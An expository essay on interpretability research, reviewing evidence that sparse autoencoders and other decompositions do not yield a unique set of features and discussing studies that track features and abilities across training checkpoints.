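The trained weights are the sum of the starting weights and a very large number of rank-one pieces, one for each example at each step. Parameter decomposition also produces a sum of rank-one pieces, but there is no reason to expect the two sums to have the same terms. Training could have built the 2×2 matrix above from zero in two steps, adding the pieces of either the first split or the second. The matrix could also have been the starting matrix of an untrained network. In a real decomposition, a single piece may combine the effects of thousands of steps scattered through training, each of which may also have altered many other pieces.

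Someone with checkpoints could test whether components correspond to steps or stages of learning. Bushnaq and colleagues propose expressing each training step in terms of the final components, to see whether it strengthens, weakens or alters existing ones or adds something new. They also suggest decomposing the difference between a model's weights before and after further training, and Cao and colleagues have a similar plan. Both teams leave this for future work, so these methods have not yet produced evidence of such a correspondence. Since the components have to add up to the final weights, they can't include a mechanism that training built and later removed, such as the memorising parts of a network that groks.

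The starting weights have no component of their own either. For the one-weight network in the first section, a decomposition would return the number 6 whatever the starting weight. Starting values can survive training, but in parts of the weights that these methods aren't designed to find. If the second number in every training input is zero, the second column of δxᵀ is always zero too, so plain gradient descent never changes the second column of W. That column still holds its starting values at the end of training, and parameter decomposition would correctly classify it as unnecessary.

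## The view that the finished network does not fix a single decomposition

Researchers who look for features in the activations or components in the weights mostly assume that a finished network has one correct set of parts, or something close to it. Critics reply that several different sets can fit the same network equally well. Their objection applies even when every weight and activation is known, so it is separate from the problem that symmetries let different weights produce the same behaviour.

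### Two dictionaries for one network

One test is to train two sparse autoencoders on the same activations and see whether they learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using one layer of Pythia-160M and dictionaries of 32,768 entries. Both autoencoders were trained on the same eight billion tokens (words or fragments of words) in the same order, and differed only in the seed for their starting weights.

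The entries in a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, and ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 per cent of the features met this standard. For dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent.

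Further runs kept producing new features. Across nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in each had no partner in the other eight. These unshared features often had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in a second run, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

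The overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose made the dictionaries larger or let more entries be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Older autoencoders, which penalise the sum of the strengths, showed more overlap than newer ones, which keep only the k largest. Earlier researchers had reported overlaps above 90 per cent for GPT-2, using small dictionaries of the older kind.

Paulo and Belrose blame the loss function, which has many local optima, meaning solutions that no small adjustment can improve. If they are right, there might still be a single best dictionary that none of the nine runs found. But a simulation by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests that an investigator could not rely on reconstruction quality to identify it. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active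 at a time and some much more common than others. They gave four kinds of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. All four accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance, but one recovered 43 per cent of the true features and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent.

Training on more data makes dictionaries more similar, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, using 5 to 50 million tokens, and compared them with one trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did. But with one common type of autoencoder, only 2 per cent of features closely matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent at 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that dictionaries trained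 on different amounts of data converge on the same features as the data grow. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the training objective has only one best set of features, which is the point in dispute.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account of the disagreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared in another run. The average was about 75 per cent. Many features reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned surface details, such as word fragments. Deleting stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones.

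Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy largely the same region of activation space. They suggest that the runs differ in the axes they use for this shared region, much as a rank-two matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways. However, the region has about 60 per cent as many effective dimensions as the whole layer, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable features, so locating it does little to identify the features inside it. The results for the stable features are more useful because they suggest that the seed has little influence on the part of the dictionary that matters most to the network.

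### Splitting, absorption and composition

Even if every run gave the same result, an investigator would still have to choose the dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members cannot be broken down further). They argue that no dictionary size gives such a set.

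Leask and colleagues cite the splitting of a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three features replaced it, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This kind of splitting might be harmless if the larger dictionary only describes the same thing in more detail, as a map of a country's regions does for the country.

Absorption causes more trouble, because it makes a feature with a clear label unreliable. Paulo and Belrose describe a case in which a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Suppose the network represents "starts with L" by the arrow (1, 0) and "lion" by the arrow (0, 1). The word "lamp" then produces the activations (1, 0), and "lion", which has both properties, produces (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reproduce these activations exactly:

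| Dictionary entries | Needed for "lamp" | Needed for "lion" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | First entry at strength 1 | Both entries at strength 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | First entry at strength 1 | Second entry at strength 1.41 |

The second dictionary represents "lion" with fewer entries and a smaller total strength, so either kind of sparsity rule favours it. But its entry for words that start with L is inactive on "lion", so anyone using that entry to detect such words would miss some for no apparent reason. More data may not help, since Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on less data often showed less absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens. A much larger dictionary might help. In Peng and colleagues' Gemini dictionaries, the feature for words that begin with "a" missed many such words in a medium-sized dictionary but few in the largest.

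Large dictionaries can also combine features that small ones represent separately. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A six-entry dictionary can describe a blue square with two entries, "blue" and "square". A nine-entry dictionary can have one for each combination, so it needs only "blue square". The larger dictionary is sparser, but its entries are less elementary.

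Leask and colleagues studied how real dictionaries of different sizes are related by inserting features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, which was now counted twice. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary mostly improved the reconstruction. A GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 entries had 657 such features compared with one of 768. One was for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest entries in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3 to it.

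Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, as people who believe in a fixed set of features would also expect. Leask and colleagues challenge that belief more directly, with evidence that the directions in large dictionaries aren't atomic. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary to describe each one as a sum of about four out of 2,304 more basic directions. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

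The parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the sums left out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. The method also finds whatever related directions have in common, regardless of the reason. The directions for Einstein and for other scientists might share a component because the network builds "Einstein" out of "scientist", or merely because similar things have similar directions. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and conclude only that training larger autoencoders is unlikely to find them.

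### Counting the explanations of a small network

These failures might be due to sparse autoencoders. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) avoids them by studying networks small enough for a systematic search through possible explanations. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed the logical function XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR. For example, a network can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it can check for "A without B" and for "B without A" and accept either. A full explanation has to state which method the network uses and which neurons perform each step.

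Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies that researchers also use on larger networks. In the one they call where-then-what, the investigator first finds a circuit, a subset of the neurons and connections that still gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then works out which logical operation each of its neurons performs. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

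A neuron's activations can be consistent with more than one interpretation of what it computes. For example, its activation might be 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. An investigator who counts anything above 0.25 as "true" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, while one who sets the threshold at 0.75 will conclude that it computes AND.

Researchers using the what-then-where strategy start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. They test each match between algorithm and neurons by replacing those neurons' activations with the ones they have on a different input, then checking that the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

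When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, which gives some hope for language models, since they perform many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

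None of the usual criteria singled out one explanation. Many circuits had no errors, many interpretations were consistent with the activations, and many matches passed the replacement test. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't resolve this either, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

This is the best evidence that several explanations can fit one network exactly, though a stricter investigator could probably discard many of them. A circuit that works when everything else is off may fail when other parts are switched back on, as happened to the 14 pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found for the closing bracket. Some of the circuits may also reflect real duplication, since two circuits are both correct if the network computes its answer twice. The neuron that could be either OR or AND is probably best described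 as counting how many inputs are true. Méloux and colleagues' search couldn't find that description because it allowed only descriptions in terms of true and false. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from their choice of language for the explanations, a choice that researchers who study larger networks also have to make.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

A feature that appears in every run still might not be something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In some cases these were the models' actual starting weights, so they could inspect the initial state directly, which Mill had thought impossible for the mind.

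Heap and colleagues scored the features with a common automatic method. A language model writes a description of a feature from examples, then uses it to judge which highlighted words in other texts activate the feature. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, the trained and random versions scored much the same at every layer. In the smallest models, the trained versions had a clearer advantage. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing, so the method doesn't give high scores to all features.

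A likely explanation is that text already has a sparse structure, which random weights preserve. Suppose the input to a layer is

x = Dz,

where the columns of D are arrows and z is a sparse list of strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The feature directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same. An autoencoder trained on the output could therefore find the same features in new directions. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, random networks with ReLUs also seemed to preserve this structure, and perhaps sharpen it. The researchers leave open how much each effect contributes in a transformer.

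Training made a difference that wasn't reflected in the scores. In the random networks, most features responded to one word or a few words at every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract meanings. Heap and colleagues therefore leave open whether sparse autoencoders find learned structure in trained models, and claim only that good average scores don't prove it. They also cite a chess study in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. A concept such as a knight fork, where one knight attacks two pieces at once, isn't tied to any rare symbol in the input, so a random network is less likely to pass it on.

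These results make it harder to infer how a network began from its finished state. Suppose a feature for the word "tariff" appears in both a finished model and its starting weights. Almost any other random starting weights would have provided a feature for that word too, because it comes from the text. An investigator would therefore learn next to nothing from the feature about the weights this particular network began with, and might mistake it for an original part that had survived training. The investigator might learn more from the feature's direction, if training had not changed it.

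Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they let the dictionary's directions move only slightly from random starting points, so that each direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Across their tests, autoencoders with such restrictions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. For changing one fact without disturbing others, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

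The directions in this version were only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. In thousands of dimensions, nearly every useful direction is almost at right angles to a random one, so the dictionary had considerable freedom to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6. But a single dictionary entry could still detect properties such as the topic or sentiment of a text with an accuracy of 0.70, whether the directions were learned or random, because some of the tens of thousands of entries will fit by chance.

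### Making dictionaries and codes agree

Walter Nelson, Theofanis Karaletsos and Francesco Locatello accept that ordinary sparse autoencoders are unstable but believe that better ones could be stable. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, they distinguish the dictionary from the code, which is the list of feature strengths the encoder assigns to a particular input. Someone who wants to know which features a sentence activates needs stable codes as well as a stable dictionary.

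They proved that the second doesn't follow from the first, using a dictionary with too many similar arrows. A simple example has four arrows of length 1 in a plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8).

The activations (1.4, 1.4) equal 1.4 times (1, 0) plus 1.4 times (0, 1). They also equal (0.8, 0.6) plus (0.6, 0.8). Both codes are exact and use two dictionary entries, but they share none. According to the theorem, for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has another that is just as sparse and accurate but uses different entries on some inputs. The theorem doesn't imply that trained dictionaries have this property.

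The restricted isometry condition that Peng and colleagues rely on would exclude such a dictionary, because it prevents small groups of arrows from replacing one another. But nobody can check the condition directly on a dictionary of realistic size. There are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 entries out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for combinations that occur in the data. Take any two inputs, and let S be the set of entries that are active on at least one of them. Their approximate condition is

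(1 − δ)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖v‖²

for every list of strengths v that uses only entries in S. D is the dictionary, and δ measures how far the condition is from holding perfectly. If δ is small, the entries in S are nearly at right angles to one another.

Suppose two autoencoders satisfy this condition and reconstruct the activations with little error, and the data contain enough different combinations of features at enough different strengths. Nelson and colleagues proved that the two dictionaries and their codes must then be nearly the same, apart from the order and sign of the entries, and that the remaining difference approaches zero as the reconstruction error does. When they later translated the proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, they found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak and had to replace it.

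They made three changes to the standard autoencoder. They allowed strengths to be negative, so that one entry can represent both a direction and its opposite. They added a penalty to the loss for departing from the approximate condition. They also replaced the single-step encoder with one that revises its code five times. The table shows how well pairs of runs agreed after each added change. The overlap of two codes is the number of entries active in both runs, divided by the number active in either.

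| Autoencoder | Simulated data: similarity of directions | Simulated data: overlap of codes | Pythia-160M: similarity of directions | Pythia-160M: overlap of codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With all three changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The simulation was a hard test for the standard autoencoder because half of the simulated strengths were negative, which it can't represent. Even so, the near-perfect agreement in the last row shows that instability isn't inevitable when the data really are sums of a few arrows.

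The results for Pythia are more modest. Allowing negative strengths raised the overlap from 0.40 to 0.63, or from roughly 23 to 31 shared entries out of 40. Adding the penalty lowered the overlap again, and the version with all three changes was slightly less stable than the standard one, although it gave the most accurate reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues suspect that its training gets stuck at poor solutions. On a vision model, the version with the penalty was the most stable, with an overlap of 0.59 compared with 0.52 for the standard autoencoder. The theorem gives only a weak guarantee in these cases, because the reconstructions of real activations still had substantial errors.

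### Agreement between runs and recovery of the truth

Nelson and colleagues call a model statistically identifiable if repeated training on unlimited data gives nearly the same dictionary and codes every time. It is structurally identifiable if training recovers the features that generated the activations. Researchers can estimate agreement between runs on any network by training more than once, but they can't measure how well training recovers the true features unless they already know them.

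Agreement is a minimum requirement, since two runs that find different features can't both have found the single true set. But runs can agree and still be wrong. They might all learn a dictionary in which the "lion" feature has absorbed part of the feature for words that start with L. Cui and colleagues give another example with three arrows spaced 120 degrees apart. If the true strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, a simple autoencoder that has learned the correct arrows outputs strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0. Two such autoencoders would agree perfectly, and both would miss two active features.

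Runs may also agree only because they started from the same seed. Some researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models using Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every autoencoder in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the matches probably depend on this.

If the network's real features formed a dictionary that met the conditions of Nelson and colleagues' theorem, any trained autoencoder that also met them would have to agree with that dictionary. But an investigator who has only the activations can't check whether the real features meet the conditions, and Nelson and colleagues don't claim that their method recovers the real features.

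### Choosing a decomposition for a purpose

Many of these researchers recommend treating decompositions as tools. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict or control what the network does. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

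This view suits many practical tasks. For example, when Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the endings of two lines of Python code, the edit worked whether or not another decomposition would also have allowed it. Similarly, an investigator who wants to detect a topic can test a feature on new texts without asking whether it is atomic.

Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify claims such as "it will never lie". Taking the pragmatic position means giving up this hope. A dictionary chosen for its usefulness can help to show that a model represents something, but it can't show that nothing has been left out. For example, each of Paulo and Belrose's nine runs produced many features that the other eight lacked.

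On this view, researchers also cannot infer how a network developed directly from the parts of a decomposition. Paulo and Belrose found that 58 per cent of features differed between two autoencoders trained on the same, unchanged network. So if a researcher trains one autoencoder on an early checkpoint and another on the finished network, and more than half of the features differ, training may not be the cause. The researcher would first have to measure how much two autoencoders trained on a single checkpoint differ, and could attribute only the additional difference to training.

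## The view that the training history is needed

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, thinks that interpretability researchers rely too heavily on finished networks. In a 2023 essay in The Gradient, she calls this habit "interpretability creationism" and compares it to an old belief about cuckoos. For centuries, Europeans regarded a cuckoo's egg as an honour for the bird that found it in her nest, and thought she fed the chick out of Christian hospitality. Darwin's work on other species that lay eggs in another bird's nest cast doubt on this, and naturalists now think the host is tricked. Saphra argues that anyone who explains a network from its final state alone is liable to tell a similarly appealing but mistaken story.

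She takes several alternative explanations from evolutionary biology. A part may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having lost its original function. It may have needed another part to develop first, as a complex eye needs light sensing. It may have grown at the expense of a competitor, or it may be a side effect of training that never had a function. She proposes repeating an analysis on several checkpoints to see whether the interpretation still makes sense. This resembles Mill's advice to find out how beliefs arise before deciding which are original.

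The cuckoo example supports a narrower conclusion than Saphra draws from it. In 1788, long before Darwin published his theory, Edward Jenner reported that a newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs and chicks out of the nest. Anyone who knew this could tell, without knowing any evolutionary history, that the host was losing her own young. Evolutionary history helps to explain why birds go on raising cuckoos despite this loss.

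Saphra also co-wrote a 2026 position paper with Biderman and others, whose title includes the words *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. Film-makers say "fix it in post" when they leave mistakes made on set for the editors to correct. Biderman and colleagues think AI developers do the same when they patch a trained model's faults without asking why it developed them. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the model itself as biased as before.

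Biderman and colleagues would judge progress by whether researchers can first predict a model's properties before training ends, then correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design a run that produces the properties they want. Developers already predict the loss routinely, but few other properties. The paper also argues that an explanation of a training process covers every model the process produces, not just the one model with a particular set of weights. Someone could accept this and still believe that a trained network's weights are enough to explain what it does.

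### Neurons that respond to one class

Class-selective neurons are the usual example of a part that researchers misread. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured how selective a neuron is by

selectivity = (m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its average activation on the class it responds to most and r is its average on all the others. A neuron in an image classifier that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

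Researchers had found that they could switch off many such neurons in trained networks with little effect on accuracy, even though each one looks like the part of a classifier that detects a single class, such as cats or cars. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos then trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. The networks still worked with much less selectivity, and some were more accurate than they were without the penalty. It remained unclear why networks develop selective neurons at all.

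Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity through the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). Over the next few epochs it fell and settled at a lower level in the early and middle layers, but it stayed high in the last layers, which determine the predicted class. In the early and middle layers, switching off the most selective neurons generally did more damage in the first epochs than later. At every stage, however, switching off random neurons did even more damage.

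Ranadive and colleagues also varied when the penalty began. The network learned much less well with a strong penalty from the start, but did almost as well as a network with no penalty if the same penalty began at the end of the first epoch or later. The researchers concluded that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers are left over from a brief phase in which those neurons were useful. They don't know how the neurons helped. The phase can't be indispensable, because when they lifted the penalty after a few epochs, the network slowly recovered over more than twenty further epochs.

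Saphra puts the result more strongly in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), saying that a network's performance improves if researchers prevent it from developing these neurons. Some of Leavitt and Morcos's networks did improve, but in the experiments by Ranadive and colleagues, preventing the neurons early hurt performance and preventing them later made little difference.

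The correction also depended less on the training history than this example's popularity suggests. Researchers switched these neurons off in finished networks and found that the networks hardly need them. They used the history to explain why the neurons are there anyway.

### Attention to grammar

A second case involves language models that learn by filling in blanked-out words. In BERT, an early model of this kind, some attention heads each specialise in one grammatical relation, such as linking verbs to their objects or nouns to their adjectives. Chen, Schwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* by recording which other word each head connects most strongly with a given word. They chose the best head for each relation and calculated how often these heads agreed with an automatic parser.

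The evidence from finished models conflicted. Other researchers had removed the grammatical heads from a trained model and found that this did more damage than removing other heads. But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 BERT models trained with different seeds, the models with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar or at filling in words. Saphra, who worked on the study, describes in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* how both findings could mislead. The heads might be vestigial but so entangled with other parts that removing them causes damage. Or they might matter a great deal, but the 25 models might vary too little for a correlation to show.

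Chen and colleagues therefore trained BERT again with three seeds and watched it learn. In each run, grammatical attention rose abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and the loss began to fall steeply at the same time. Just afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To find out whether the attention caused the improvement, they changed the objective to

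loss = ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ suppresses this attention and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps. The last column is an average over a standard set of language tasks.

| Grammatical attention | Ordinary loss | Grammar test | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
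| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Promoting the attention made it rise earlier and made the model's grammar improve earlier. Suppressing it prevented the sudden improvement and left the model worse at grammar. This is much better evidence of a causal link than the order of events alone. It also supports the view that these heads matter, which the comparison of 25 finished models had cast doubt on.

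It is less clear that the specialised heads themselves were responsible. The penalty applies to the strongest attention between related words in any head, so it hinders every strategy that relies on such attention. The suppressed models also scored 0.67 on a test where guessing scores 0.5, so they learned some grammar by other means.

The effect of suppressing grammatical attention depended on when the suppression stopped, and nobody could have learned this from a finished model. In the suppressed models, a different strategy appeared after about 6,000 steps. When Chen and colleagues stopped the suppression before then, grammatical attention developed sooner and more strongly than usual. When they continued it for long enough, the sudden rise never came. However, the small advantage from suppressing the attention for 3,000 steps was no longer significant after longer training.

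### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Both studies tracked something their authors had defined in advance. To follow features that nobody has defined, researchers have to extract them from each checkpoint and match them across checkpoints. They can train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, but *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that matching is then error-prone, because autoencoders trained with different seeds learn partly different features.

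The alternative is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on many checkpoints at once. It gives each feature a single strength on a given text, which applies to all the checkpoints, and a separate arrow for each checkpoint. Writing z(x) for the list of strengths on input x and D_t for the matrix of arrows at checkpoint t, the reconstruction of that checkpoint's activations is

ŷ_t = D_t·z(x) + b_t.

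Suppose a feature has strength 2 on some text, and its arrow is (0, 0) at the start of training, (1, 0) at an intermediate checkpoint and (0.6, 0.8) at the end. The feature contributes nothing at first, then (2, 0), then (1.2, 1.6). The arrow's growth from length 0 to length 1 shows that the feature appeared during training, and its later change of direction shows that the feature then rotated.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. In the middle layers, most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random starting network, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Features that respond to the preceding word mostly appeared between steps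 1,000 and 5,000, and those that detect repeated sequences mostly after step 10,000. In the first two layers of the smaller model, most features were present from the start.

Most of the features that formed during training lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. This figure understates their persistence, because Ge and colleagues used 32 Pythia checkpoints, including all 11 saved in the first 512 steps. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and survived to the end would therefore appear in only 21 of them, or 66 per cent. The features' directions kept changing, however. Their directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly at right angles, though the final directions still resembled those from shortly after step 1,000.

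Crosscoders tend to find this kind of persistence. Each feature has a single strength per text throughout training, so a feature that gradually came to respond to different texts would probably appear as one feature fading and another growing. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) deals with another complication, features that migrate towards deeper layers of an image model. Someone tracking a single layer would record such a move as a disappearance.

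Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied when features matter to a task as well as when they exist. They tested Pythia-1B on subject-verb agreement at three checkpoints, after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. For each feature, they estimated how much switching it off would affect the answer at each checkpoint, then divided each estimate by the sum of all three. A feature for the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so its influence faded. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so nearly all its influence was at the last checkpoint. The model was about equally accurate at the last two checkpoints, but many of the features that affected its answers had changed.

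A feature for "man" had shares of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. If these estimates are right, the feature mattered early, stopped mattering and then mattered again. An investigator with only the first and last checkpoints would wrongly conclude that it had been in use all along. The shares are relative, though, so they don't measure how large the effects were.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) give the best numbers on how many features survive, in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They trained separate autoencoders on four layers of two Pythia models at seven checkpoints. They matched features whose activity on the same texts correlated at 0.5 or higher, and called a feature a carrier if it was stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after the first.

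| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Active features at the end of training | 2,408 | 4,114 |
| Carriers | 51 | 49 |
| Carriers already weakly active before training | 35–40% | 31% |
| Carriers present by step 1,000 | 73% | 59% |
| Features at step 1,000 that survive to the end: most broadly active quarter | 43% | 38% |
| Features at step 1,000 that survive to the end: most narrowly active quarter | 0.6% | 0.4% |

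Most carriers therefore already existed before 1 per cent of training was complete, when the models still predicted text badly. But carriers are only 1 or 2 per cent of the final features, so these figures don't show what share of all final features formed early. The definition is also biased towards early features, because one that first appeared after step 40,000 couldn't be stable in four checkpoints. As Heap and colleagues' work on random networks suggests, a feature that is active before training may also come from the text and depend little on the particular starting weights.

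The low survival rates may partly reflect disagreement between the autoencoders. To survive from step 1,000 to the end, a feature must be matched five times in a row. If each match had an independent 42 per cent chance, the rate Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia-160M, about 1 per cent of features would survive even if the network never changed. Stecher and colleagues used a different matching rule, and some features match far more reliably than others, so the real effect is probably smaller. But Gerasimov and colleagues found that rarely active features differ most between runs, which could explain some of the gap between the broad and narrow features in the table.

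Stecher and colleagues also removed all the carriers at once. In the smaller model this raised the loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of broad features that had not lasted as long, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. In the larger model the increases were 0.52 and 0.14, with ranges well apart. So two features that look alike at the end of training can differ in importance depending on how long they have existed. In the smaller model, removing the 19 carriers with unclear meanings, many of which respond to encoding errors and stray fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91. Removing the 32 with clearer meanings made almost no difference.

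The inputs a carrier responds to stabilized early in training, but its direction kept changing. At step 1,000, the carriers' directions were almost unrelated to their final ones. When Stecher and colleagues put the early directions into the finished smaller model, the loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the carriers. Ge and colleagues found the same change in direction with a different method. So even when a feature lasts throughout training, its final direction is a poor guide to its initial one.

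### Abilities that form and disappear

Checkpoints can also reveal abilities that a network had and lost. One example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that this ability can disappear while training is still reducing the loss, contrary to what researchers had mostly assumed.

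Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth to label. Three of the eight were always examples of the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels instead. To find out which it was doing, the researchers tested it on sequences in which the characters had new, randomly chosen labels, so that only a network that used the examples could do better than chance.

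Performance on this test rose and then declined, while memorised answers slowly improved and the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the ability peaked. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. The ability disappeared in both shallow and deep networks, but more slowly when there were more kinds of character to learn. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the ability from disappearing. Grokking is the opposite change, from memorised answers to a general method.

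Someone who examined the final network would find that it could not use the new labels, and might reasonably conclude that it had never learned to. But some of the circuits behind the lost ability survive. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that the network's final strategy is a hybrid of memorising and using the examples, and that it shares some circuits with the lost strategy. In their experiments, in-context learning could emerge quickly only because these shared circuits were already developing for the final strategy. An investigator with good tools could find the surviving circuits, but nothing in them would by itself reveal that the network had once used them for something else.

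In the one-weight network from the first section, the final weight kept no trace of the history. Two training runs of a large network are unlikely to end with exactly the same weights, so those weights may preserve more of the history. Recovering a lost circuit from a large network depends on what traces the circuit left and whether something else could have left the same ones.

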